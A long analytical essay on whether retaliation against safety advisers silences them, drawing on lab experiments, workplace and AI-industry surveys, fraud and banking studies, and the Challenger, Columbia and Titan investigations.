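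In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates set supply strategy for a small chain of bookshops. According to ExpertFile's *Ethan Burris*, Burris told one randomly chosen member that the inventory system was flawed and supplied data about a better one. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) describes what appears to be the same exercise, and adds that the option the team first favoured only seemed better. The more a member challenged that option, the lower the leader rated the member's performance and the less valuable the leader found the comments. So leaders could mark people down for giving them true information they needed. However, Burris did not randomise how often each member objected, and members who objected often may have irritated leaders for other reasons.

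Safety advice does not always count as challenging in his sense. An engineer who defends an existing test against a plan to drop it is supporting current policy, though a leader who wants the test gone may not see it that way. The definition also covers many objections unrelated to harm. Listeners can take both warnings and suggestions for improvement as a challenge (MacMillan, 2020).

More recent work looks at how managers treat people after they speak up. A 2025 study combined a field survey with an experiment in which participants received randomly assigned descriptions of employees who differed in how they spoke up and in how much they helped the leader. AlphaGalileo's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* reports that participants were less inclined to empower challengers and more inclined to empower supporters. This resembles reassignment, in that the challenger keeps the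 job but gets less authority. The researchers argued that personal helpfulness would make a challenge feel less threatening, and NC State University's *Why Do Leaders Like Bootlickers* (2025) says that the results mostly supported their predictions. If so, an adviser's influence may depend partly on favours unrelated to whether the advice is right.

A good relationship with the boss may not be enough to get concerns raised or heard. The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships* describes research in which employees who felt close to their leaders were no more likely to bring them challenging messages, and leaders were no more receptive to such messages from people they felt close to.

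Advice may go unheard partly because managers are insecure. Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014), in *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, found that managers who doubted their own competence asked for less input, and that their staff spoke up less. They attributed this to the managers' defensiveness. Advice can therefore go unspoken without anyone rejecting it, and a rule protecting the adviser would not make the manager any more interested in hearing it. The finding gives some support to Friebel and Raith's idea that a boss who feels safe may listen better, although their model is about a boss who fears being replaced by a subordinate.

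### From the laboratory to a safety team

The stakes in the Hamburg game were tiny. Losing a wage of 40 points meant losing €2.67, and only if that round was among the three out of 30 that the experimenters drew for payment. A safety researcher at a technology company could lose a salary, shares and perhaps a career. Fear is probably stronger there than in the game, but other effects would not necessarily be larger. False reports carried no penalty in the game, and Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer of them where a baseless claim can damage someone's reputation or future job prospects.

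The game also made the truth unusually easy to establish, because the employee knew whether the employer had misbehaved and any investigation settled the matter. Safety staff often have to argue about a probability that an investigation might not settle before the product goes on sale. When a leader rejects such a warning, an observer can't mark the decision right or wrong as the experimenters could.

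The experiment with garment workers in Bangladesh is more convincing on fear of retaliation because the workers had real jobs and supervisors. But they averaged less than seven years of schooling and were describing things done to them personally. An AI researcher objecting to a product launch may find another employer more easily and feel less personally wronged, so the size of the Bangladesh effect doesn't carry over, even if its direction does.

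None of these researchers dismissed safety advisers at random and measured how their colleagues responded. In the Hamburg game, dismissed employees returned in the next round and the groups changed each time, so the game could not show whether a dismissal frightens the remaining team or deprives it of expertise. A proper test of the chilling effect would have to compare whole workplaces, because news of a dismissal reaches everyone who works there. Randomising whole workplaces is possible. Evidence for Action's *Whistleblowing and Worker Well-being* describes a trial in Bangladesh that assigns entire factories to treatment or control and surveys workers by phone over 12 months. But although a factory owner may well agree to have a reporting scheme assigned at random, no reasonable employer would choose whom to dismiss that way.

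Researchers could more easily randomise what people learn about a dismissal than the dismissal itself. They might tell one group of engineers that a colleague lost her job for leaking documents, tell a second group the same thing but add that she had criticised a launch, and then ask both groups to review a flawed design. The difference in the number of flaws they raised would measure how much suspecting a pretext discourages people from speaking up, at least among people who had never met her.

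## What surveys and company records show about retaliation and silence

Researchers study real workplaces by surveying employees or using records that companies and regulators keep for other reasons. Unlike the students in the Hamburg game, the people in this research had real salaries to lose. But employees who are too frightened to speak up may also be too frightened to answer a survey, and the records don't include concerns that nobody raised.

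### What employees keep from their bosses

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees, including the "yes man" in information systems. The interviewees were volunteers from four part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. Of the 40, 34 (85%) said they had at some point felt that they could not openly raise a concern with someone above them.

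That figure is less alarming than it looks because it includes anyone who had ever held back even one complaint. About half of the group also said they generally felt comfortable speaking to their bosses about problems. Much of what people held back had little to do with safety. The most common topic was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%) and pay (27.5%). Ethical or fairness issues came up in 20% of the interviews.

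Most people gave more than one reason for keeping quiet.

| Reason for silence | Share of the 40 people |
|---|---|
| Their own inexperience or junior position | 32.5% |
| Fear of a bad label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| A hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| A belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
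| Worry about upsetting or harming someone else | 20% |
| A poor relationship with their supervisor | 20% |

In these interviews, nine people mentioned retaliation and ten mentioned futility, so fear of punishment and a sense of futility were about equally common reasons for silence. If fear also includes the fear of becoming known as a troublemaker, it was probably much more common than futility. A rule against dismissing advisers would reassure people who expect to lose their jobs, but do little for those who expect colleagues to stop inviting them to meetings.

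Milliken and her co-authors speculate that being labelled a "troublemaker" could do an employee lasting harm. Colleagues would trust the employee less and stop cooperating, making it harder for the employee to do the job well. If a manager later dismisses the employee for poor performance, the performance may really be poor. It would then be hard to call that reason a pretext, even though the trouble began when the employee spoke up.

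Some of the interviews come close to describing a chilling effect. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uneasy about raising it. A woman in advertising said she had seen "people's throats torn out" for complaining about broken promises. A man in financial services watched his employer phase out a co-worker without a clear explanation. He thought he had a moral duty to object, but expected to be fired or fall out of favour, and did nothing. Another man said his accounting firm treated people who left as traitors instead of trying to find out why they left.

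These accounts come from a small group of fairly young people who knew what the interviews were about when they volunteered. Milliken and her co-authors thought that MBA students would be embarrassed to admit they had stayed silent, which would make the 85% figure too low. But people with a story about a bad boss may have been keener to take part, which would make it too high.

Later work puts more weight on powerlessness. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across a wide range of industries, from which Morrison, See and Pan concluded that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence. If a company dismisses its most persistent adviser, colleagues may decide that arguing is a waste of time even if they aren't afraid. A survey that measured only fear would not detect this change.

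### What a retaliation rate measures

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI) runs one of the longest series of surveys on the subject. A predecessor body began it in the United States in 1994, and according to Jaeger the 2023 edition covered more than 70,000 employees in 42 countries. The survey asks employees whether they observed misconduct, whether they reported it, and whether they suffered retaliation afterwards. The ECI's report on the 2021 edition describes the last measure as the retaliation employees perceive after reporting misconduct (ECI, 2021). The reporting rate is therefore a share of the employees who observed misconduct, and the retaliation rate is a share of those who reported it.

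An earlier edition of PR Newswire's *Global Workplace Survey* found high rates of reporting alongside high rates of retaliation, roughly the opposite of what one would expect if retaliation frightens people into silence. India had the highest rates of both reporting (82%) and retaliation (74%). In the United States, reporting reached a record while retaliation doubled.

This does not show that retaliation is harmless. Suppose two companies each have 100 employees with a concern to raise, and half of the concerns would embarrass a manager. At both companies, managers punish 60% of the people who raise an embarrassing concern and nobody else. Staff at the first company raise 80% of each kind of concern. Staff at the second have learned to be careful, and raise only 10% of the embarrassing concerns but 80% of the others.

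| | Outspoken staff | Careful staff |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised | 80 | 45 |
| People punished | 24 | 3 |
| Retaliation rate among those who spoke | 30% | 7% |
| Embarrassing concerns that stayed hidden | 10 | 45 |

The second company's managers are just as vindictive, but its retaliation rate is low because they have intimidated staff into silence. A company where nobody dared to raise anything embarrassing would have no retaliation to report. The American figures might therefore mean that managers became harsher, or that staff became braver and started to raise more dangerous subjects. The difference between India and other countries could also come from what people are willing to call retaliation.

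Surveys can also understate retaliation for simpler reasons. A company that surveys its own staff, as the aircraft maker Boeing did about pressure on its engineers, does not hear from anyone it has dismissed. If 200 employees raise concerns, and the company dismisses 20 of them and denies promotion to another 30, it has punished 25% of them. A survey of the 180 who remain would put the figure at 17%, even if everyone answered truthfully. Some people who were denied promotion would never learn the reason, which could lower the figure further.

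Self-reports can also overstate retaliation, because bad things happen to people who never complained. If 10% of all staff lose a bonus or get an unwelcome transfer in a normal year, about 10% of those who raised a concern will too, even if nobody retaliates. Some of them will sincerely believe it happened because they spoke up. To correct for this, researchers need to know what happened to similar people who said nothing. Mechtenberg and her co-authors could make that comparison in their game, but surveys that ask about retaliation only if the respondent raised a concern don't allow it.

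Even with full information, people may disagree about whether a particular case was retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised, and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. Her case would probably count as retaliation in a survey she answered, but not in a count published by OpenAI.

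### Why surveys give such different figures for fear

Many surveys ask what people would do if they saw misconduct, and the answers overstate how often people report it. Ethisphere, a firm that assesses companies' ethics programmes, says in *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture* that more than 85% of employees say they would report misconduct, but fewer than half do so when they see it. It gives fear of retaliation as the main reason.

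Some of that gap could have another explanation, because the 85% comes from employees in general and the lower figure only from those who have witnessed misconduct. Witnesses are more likely to work in places where misconduct is common, and where reporting it may well be more dangerous or less useful. Employees at well-run companies who say they would report misconduct might be right.

Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) reports that one in three of more than 1,000 Americans surveyed said fear of negative consequences would stop them from reporting misconduct. In a comment on Ethisphere's 2025 data, Outten & Golden also says that fear is the reason given by 59% of a much smaller group, the people who say they would not report misconduct. If this group is the fewer than 15% of employees left after the more than 85% in Ethisphere's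 data who would report it, then fewer than 9% of all employees expect to keep quiet out of fear (0.59 × 0.15).

One survey suggests that fear would silence a third of workers, and another suggests less than a tenth. The surveys covered different people and probably used different questions. Ethisphere (2025) analysed more than 1.2 million responses, but they came from only 98 companies, and companies that survey their staff about ethics are unlikely to be typical. More responses from the same companies would not make the sample more representative. Outten & Golden, a law firm with a whistleblower practice, has a commercial interest in the subject. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many safety advisers are afraid.

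A company could learn more by repeating one survey than by comparing itself with these averages. If it asks the same question in the same words every six months, any bias in the wording should stay roughly constant, so a sudden rise in reported fear after a dismissal would be worth investigating. The company would also need to notice who had stopped answering.

### Surveys of staff at AI companies

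*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Fifty-four percent said this had happened more than once.

The headline describes these as safety concerns, but the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy. The 82% would include anyone who kept quiet about a colleague exaggerating a product's accuracy, as well as anyone who kept quiet about a serious danger. How to interpret the figure also depends heavily on who counts as an AI worker. The term could cover both a researcher who tests a leading company's newest model for dangerous abilities and a programmer who adds a chatbot to a shopping site.

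The 82% also doesn't establish that AI companies are unusual. More than 20 years earlier, Milliken and her co-authors found a figure of 85% among people in fields such as finance, consulting and advertising. The questions differed, but both counted anyone who had kept quiet even once. Most people in most industries will probably say yes to a question that broad.

In the Movchan survey, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry as a reason for silence, and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting (the process by which staff gradually gain full ownership of shares). A guarantee against dismissal might protect an adviser's shares, but it could not stop other companies from refusing to hire her later.

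The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, has designed a more careful survey with Coventry University. It invites employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer questions about barriers to speaking up, which channels exist for raising concerns, and how their companies evaluate those concerns. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI was still collecting responses in June 2026.

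Anonymity makes it harder to know who is answering. AIWI plans to check respondents partly by how it recruited them and partly with trivial questions that only an insider could answer. It promises not to collect metadata (information about how and when somebody used the site), but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. There may be an innocent explanation, but a wary employee of an AI company is likely to notice the inconsistency.

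A survey with an open invitation has no meaningful response rate, and its result could be far too high or far too low. For example, the companies might employ 1,000 safety staff, of whom 200 have held back an objection. If 30% of those 200 answer because they feel strongly about it, but only 10% of the other 800 do, 60 of the 140 responses would come from people who held back. The survey would then show that 43% held back, when the true share is 20%. If instead only 5% of the 200 answer because the rest are afraid, the survey would show 11%.

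AIWI published comments from insiders in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. One said they knew little about their company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Another expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". If that expectation is typical, a count of dismissals would miss most of what staff fear. AIWI adds that companies in general sometimes move the person who complained to another team and leave the people responsible for the misconduct where they are. Company records may show such a reassignment as an ordinary transfer.

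AIWI chose these comments while campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and it did not present them as a representative sample. It also said it had an "okay" impression of at least one company. At the time, OpenAI was the only one of the six companies AIWI looked at that had published its policy, and none of the major AI companies had published data on how well their internal channels worked.

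The design of a reporting channel can affect who uses it, and so how the number of reports should be interpreted. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. An employee who saw that as a conflict of interest might tell a colleague instead of making an official report. A low number of reports could therefore mean that staff had little to report or that they did not trust the lawyers.

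### Records that begin with a scandal

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales used public records instead of surveys to trace who had exposed alleged frauds at large American companies. Most of the named employees who had done so said that the company had dismissed them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their duties. Unlike many counts, the study covers reassignments as well as dismissals.

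The finding shows that severe retaliation was common in cases that became public, but it doesn't show how likely retaliation is for any employee who reports a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 employees report a suspected fraud to their managers. In 900 cases, the company fixes the problem quietly and punishes 45 of the employees (5%). In the other 100, it ignores the warnings, the employees go public, and it punishes 80 of them. The overall risk is 12.5%, but a researcher who studied only the public cases would find 80%.

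The bias also works in the other direction. Perhaps another 200 employees started to complain but stopped when they were threatened. That retaliation worked, so the fraud may never have come out, and their cases would not appear on any list of scandals. Researchers who start from exposed fraud miss both the companies that listen and the companies that are best at silencing people, and nobody knows which group is larger.

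Fraud also differs from most of what safety advisers warn about, because it is illegal and an investigation can often establish that it happened, as with misbehaviour in the Hamburg game. Managers have less reason to hide a warning about a legal product with an uncertain risk than to hide evidence of a crime, but they also find it easier to disregard the adviser as an alarmist.

The same kind of selection affects most collections of whistleblower cases, including those from AI companies. AIWI reviewed six named AI whistleblowers and found that all had tried internal channels before going outside, and that every case had led to some change at the company. When a case attracts attention, the public is more likely to learn the whistleblower's name and the company is more likely to change something, so these six cases do not show that going public always works.

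Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, studied cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries and recorded dozens of features of each. Their findings suggest that a government programme would work better if it paid whistleblowers, protected them and let them report anonymously. The cases are a good source on what whistleblowers say motivated them. But testing whether protection affected their decision to report would also require studying people who saw something similar, had the same protection or lack of it, and said nothing.

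AIWI's campaign text cites a more reassuring figure from the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. Three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to deal with the matter inside their organisations. People who go to the regulator have therefore usually given their employer a chance to act. The figure doesn't show how often internal reports succeed, because employees whose companies fixed the problem had little reason to contact the regulator.

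Counts of reported retaliation are hardest to interpret when they are zero. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, tracks whistleblowing and retaliation at each company in its safety index. In November 2025 it found no publicly reported incidents at OpenAI since the previous edition that summer, while Google had a new whistleblower case. OpenAI may have treated its staff well in those months. Staff may also have kept quiet, or raised concerns internally and suffered for it without telling a journalist. The index entry would be the same in each case.

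### When more complaints are a good sign

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses records from a firm that runs internal reporting systems for many American companies. The records include complaints that never reached the press. Companies whose staff filed more internal reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and government fines later.

This study suggests that a rise in complaints can mean that staff trust the system, or that managers are learning about problems while they can still fix them. An executive might well take the same rise as a sign that the company is getting worse.

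The strongest objection is that good management could explain both halves of the result. Managers who welcome complaints probably also train their staff properly and obey the law. Their companies would face fewer lawsuits even if the reporting system broke down for a year. Stubben and Welch could compare companies of similar size in similar industries, but they could not observe everything that makes a company well run. The reports also covered much more than safety, and a company that handles harassment complaints well may still ignore safety warnings from its engineers.

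A similar objection applies to research on advisers' standing. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli studied American banks around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. A bank's chief risk officer warns when the bank is taking on too much risk, and is roughly banking's equivalent of a safety adviser. Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of the strength of each bank's risk management that took account of whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how senior the officer was, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Pay is a rough measure of influence, but it is hard for a bank to fake because the bank has to spend the money.

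Banks that scored higher before the crisis tended to take less risk and come through it in better shape. This fits the model by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, in which a risk manager can restrain a trader only with real authority. It also suggests that a reassignment could matter a great deal. An organisation that moves its safety chief's post down two levels may lose much of the protection even if it keeps the same person in the job.

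But banks choose how much authority to give their risk officers. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the officer's authority may not be the reason the bank takes less risk. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to reduce this problem. Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the influence of a culture that never changes, but it doesn't help if the board became more cautious and promoted the risk officer in the same year. A reckless board that copied a cautious bank's organisation chart might therefore reduce its risk very little.

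### Evidence on cause

To test whether fear of losing a job causes silence, researchers need something that changes the cost of dismissal but is unrelated to how much there is to complain about. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses unemployment benefits for this purpose. American states set their own benefit levels and change them at different times. When a state raises its benefits, dismissal becomes a little less costly for every worker there, including those considering reporting their employer.

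One study of employees' workplace safety complaints to the federal regulator broadly found that complaints rose in a state after its benefits went up, but did not rise in other states over the same period. This makes the change in benefits a plausible cause. Managers had not become nicer and the law on retaliation had not changed, but workers had less to lose by complaining.

This is stronger evidence of cause than the surveys or the studies of fraud, hotlines and banks provide, since those can show only that things tend to occur together. But it holds only if the states that raised benefits were otherwise comparable with those that didn't. A state that becomes more generous to the unemployed may also start telling workers about their rights, which could increase complaints by itself. Working conditions might have changed at the same time, for example if a growing economy allowed the state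 to pay more and led factories to hire inexperienced staff.

The result applies only partly to safety advice. These workers complained to a regulator, whereas an adviser usually has to persuade her own boss. Advisers can also have far more money at stake than any plausible rise in unemployment benefits would cover. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI at nearly $2 million. American states also generally refuse benefits to workers fired for serious misconduct, so an employer who uses misconduct as a pretext can deprive a worker of both the job and the benefits.

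Heese and Pérez-Cavazos tested whether people speak up more when losing a job costs them less, but not whether people speak up less after seeing a colleague dismissed. A large company could study that with its own records by counting the concerns each team raised before and after a dismissal and comparing the counts with those from other teams.

For instance, a team might raise 20 concerns a quarter, four of them from a specialist whom the company then dismisses. The next quarter, the team raises 12, while the number raised by other teams falls by 10%. Four of the eight missing concerns are the specialist's own, which is the removal effect. Her colleagues used to raise 16, and a 10% fall would have brought that to about 14. They raise 12, so the chilling effect would be about two concerns a quarter, a drop of roughly one in six.

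With numbers this small, a difference of two could easily be chance, so the company would have to combine data from many dismissals. It would also need to consider other causes, since managers may be more likely to dismiss people from teams already in conflict with them. If news of the dismissal frightened the other teams too, part of their 10% fall would also be a chilling effect, and the estimate of two would be too low.

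## What accident investigations show about overruled engineers

Counting the concerns a team raises can show that it is raising fewer, but not what happened to a particular warning. After a fatal accident, investigators can demand documents and question the people involved, so they can often trace a warning from the engineer who gave it to the manager who rejected it. They have traced warnings in this way after accidents involving two space shuttles, a submersible and an airliner. We can therefore ask the same four questions about each case, including whether anyone recorded the advice and whether a dismissal or reassignment came before or after it.

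### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters for NASA, had advised against launching because rubber stiffens in the cold and seals more slowly. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed that evening almost hour by hour.

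The forecast temperature for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985, and that flight had the worst leak of hot gas past the first seal in a joint. In a teleconference that began at 8:45 pm, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F. Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's booster manager, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice.

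Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, disputed the reasoning, and their objections had some substance. A flight in October 1985 had leaked at 75°F, so cold did not look like the deciding factor. Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who argued hardest for a delay, could not quantify the danger when they asked him to. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials later said the engineers' data "didn't hold together".

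The commission later found heat damage to the O-rings on every launch below 61°F, but on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above. The people on the call that night had compared only the flights with damage, which hid the link between cold and damage. The engineers may have lost the argument partly because they had not made the best case their own records allowed.

Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing their case, with photographs and a sketch, until they saw they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers decided to recommend the launch. Boisjoly recalled no engineer speaking in favour of it. Mason remembered a rational discussion that covered tests in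 which a badly cut O-ring had still sealed, and said the remarks from Marshall had made little difference to him. The commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

Lund's explanation is probably the most useful. He said Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that it would fail, and they couldn't. Managers who demand proof of failure can reject almost any safety advice without threatening anyone.

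Thiokol's managers overruled the advice, and Marshall's managers then suppressed it by stopping it from going any higher. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked on the call whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Reinartz's deputy had suggested that he alert Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager at the next level up. Reinartz and Mulloy phoned Aldrich shortly before midnight to discuss rough seas in the booster recovery area, but they didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy said that managers at his level had settled the issue, and that they settled many problems without telling Aldrich. Neither Aldrich nor the launch director, Gene Thomas, knew of Thiokol's objection when Challenger took off. Thomas testified that he would not have launched if he had known, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that fully informed leaders would have gone ahead.

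Nothing in the testimony about that night suggests that anyone feared for his job. Boisjoly told the commission that he had stated his case and accepted the managers' right to decide. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued with Mulloy and Reinartz during the private discussion and again after the call, although Hardy and Mulloy also remembered him making a technical point that seemed to favour launching.

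McDonald told the commission that the teleconference had taken place, according to the Online Ethics Center, and both he and Boisjoly gave damaging testimony. That spring Thiokol took away much of McDonald's authority and kept Boisjoly away from NASA's staff. The commission's chairman, William Rogers, objected publicly that the company seemed to be punishing them for telling the truth. Thiokol denied this and described the changes as a reorganisation. After protests in Congress, it put McDonald in charge of redesigning the booster joint. Because the reassignments came after the accident, they cannot explain why the advice failed in January. They may have made other Thiokol engineers more careful with investigators, but nobody measured whether they did.

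### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. After 81.7 seconds, a piece of insulating foam between 21 and 27 inches long broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to NASA (2011). Engineers reviewing the launch film noticed the strike the next day. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board.

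Meanwhile, several engineers wanted spy satellites or military telescopes to photograph the wing. *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003) reports, based on e-mails that NASA later released, that the leader of the mission management team never knew of three such requests. NASA officially withdrew one of them, and a senior official at headquarters turned down an offer of help from a military surveillance agency.

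The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave a slightly different account in its final report twelve days later. Linda Ham, who led the management team, had heard that somebody wanted pictures. She asked around, found nobody who would claim a formal requirement for them, and stopped the effort to get them. The engineers assessing the damage took this as a refusal. They were in much the same position as Lund in 1986, because they had to show that the pictures were necessary and could not do so without them.

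One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an e-mail saying that the refusal bordered on irresponsible. He never sent it, and later explained that he did not want to go over his managers' heads. Without the saved draft, investigators would have had only his memory of the objection. His silence fits the definition of suppressed advice, but it came from deference to the chain of command and doesn't seem to have been a reaction to a colleague's dismissal.

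Ham and her colleagues had reasons too. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and she told her team that they couldn't do much about it during the mission anyway. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* recounts that early in the shuttle programme, NASA's engineers considered foam loss dangerous, partly because the heat shield was so fragile that a thumbnail could mark it. But as shuttles kept returning safely, foam strikes came to look more like a maintenance problem.

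It is uncertain whether photographs would have saved the crew. Harold Gehman, who chaired the investigation, blamed bureaucracy for NASA's failure to accept the offer of images, but nobody knew at the time whether the images would have changed the outcome, according to Furniss. A NASA study for the board later concluded that a rescue by a second shuttle would have been risky but possible if managers had recognised the damage early in the flight.

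Two days after the Columbia accident, the New York Times reported that NASA had removed five of the nine members of its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, and two consultants, after the panel warned of future safety problems with the shuttle. A sixth member had resigned in protest. Some of those removed believed NASA wanted to suppress their criticism. NASA said it had changed the panel's charter to bring in younger and more skilled members, and it denied punishing anyone for the warning.

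The panel members were removed before the accident, but they were outside advisers who would have had no part in deciding whether to photograph the wing. Their main worry was long-term underfunding. Richard Blomberg, the panel's former chairman, told Congress in April 2002 that he had never been so concerned about shuttle safety, and added that he was thinking of later flights rather than the next one. The removals may have made other critics more cautious, but the investigation traced the failure to get the images to people who were still in their jobs.

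The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's broader explanation was NASA's culture, which it believed could outlast reorganisations and the reassignment of key personnel. It also described the attitudes of shuttle managers and engineers as overconfident and often bureaucratic. If the board is right about culture, replacing the managers who ignored a warning may not help the next engineer who gives one.

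The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already explained Challenger in similar terms. She argued that NASA's staff gradually came to accept a known flaw as normal, and that the agency's layers of administration kept people from seeing what others knew. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) reports that Vaughan largely wrote the board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so the chapter's agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation.

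### Titan

On 18 June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded while descending to the wreck of the Titanic. All five people on board died, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was chief executive of OceanGate, the company that built Titan. This is the only one of the four cases in which a company is known to have dismissed safety advisers years before the accident.

David Lochridge was OceanGate's director of marine operations. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) includes his account and company documents, but identifies him only by his job title. He inspected the first version of Titan and on 18 January 2018 submitted a written report listing 26 components that needed correction or further attention. He advised against using the vessel in trials until OceanGate had dealt with them. The next day he argued in a meeting for more tests of the carbon-fibre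 hull. Stockton Rush, the chief executive, recorded the meeting, which lasted just over two hours.

OceanGate dismissed Lochridge four days after the meeting and never formally answered the inspection report. In the dismissal letter, the company wrote that he and Rush had reached an impasse over the hull and that ending his employment was "the only option". Employers usually give a reason other than the disagreement, and outsiders then argue over whether it is a pretext.

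In February 2018 Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency handling retaliation complaints from seamen. OceanGate sued him in June, alleging that he had broken a confidentiality agreement by sharing information with the agency. The OSHA investigator, who had a backlog of other cases, regarded the lawsuit as a warning sign of intimidation but never began a full investigation. The investigator's e-mail to alert the Coast Guard did not arrive. In December Lochridge withdrew his complaint. He cited the lack of progress and the emotional toll, and said he and his wife just wanted it to be over.

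The consultancy Aerossurance wrote in *OceanGate Titan* that the implosion proved David Lochridge's concerns right. That goes a little too far, because the hull he inspected was not the one that imploded. OceanGate retired the first hull after it cracked and built the second in 2021. His wider argument, that the company should test a hull thoroughly before putting people in it, applied to both.

OceanGate's director of engineering had helped sideline Lochridge and had met his warnings with hostility. He was in a similar position himself in the spring of 2019, when test data suggested that the hull was flexing too much and Rush asked him to approve that summer's expedition to the Titanic. He refused, and Rush scheduled more test dives. On 29 May a pilot with a torch found a crack about four feet long in the hull. OceanGate cancelled the expedition and told its customers that the support ship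 had withdrawn, without mentioning the crack.

OceanGate dismissed the director of engineering in July. Rush's letter referred to structural changes after the cancellation. By the director's account, Rush told him over lunch that two board members thought the director should have known the hull was faulty, and that either he or Rush had to go. The director believes his refusal to approve the hull led to his dismissal. Rush cannot give his side, and an engineer who is right to block a dive can still be partly to blame for a bad design.

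The case of Titan's first director of engineering comes unusually close to a test of whether a removal matters, because there were signs of damage both before and after his. In 2022, people inside Titan heard a loud bang as it surfaced from its 80th dive, and its sensor readings afterwards pointed to a serious structural failure. The last director of engineering left early in 2023 because he thought the company was compromising safety too much. Rush did not replace him, and the dives went ahead. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that leaving the post vacant removed someone who might have blocked the 2023 expedition, as the first director had blocked the one in 2019.

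The comparison is suggestive but imperfect. OceanGate still had a director of engineering in July 2022, yet Titan dived again four days after the bang. In 2019, the crack kept Titan from the wreck at least as much as the director's refusal did. But the empty post also meant that nobody had the job of checking the data. Three of the eight acoustic sensors showed no activity from Dive 75 to Dive 83, and the previous director told investigators he had not known this.

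Investigators also listed OceanGate's dismissals of senior staff, and the threat of more, among eight primary causes of the accident, because these discouraged employees and contractors from raising safety concerns. Staff feared for their careers in the wider submersible industry as well as for their jobs. Some people still spoke up. In 2022 a contractor complained about the navigation system and passed on passengers' worries about the bang. A director told her that she had a bad attitude and no "explorer mindset", and OceanGate sent her home before her contract ended. The investigators had no way to count the warnings that other people kept to themselves.

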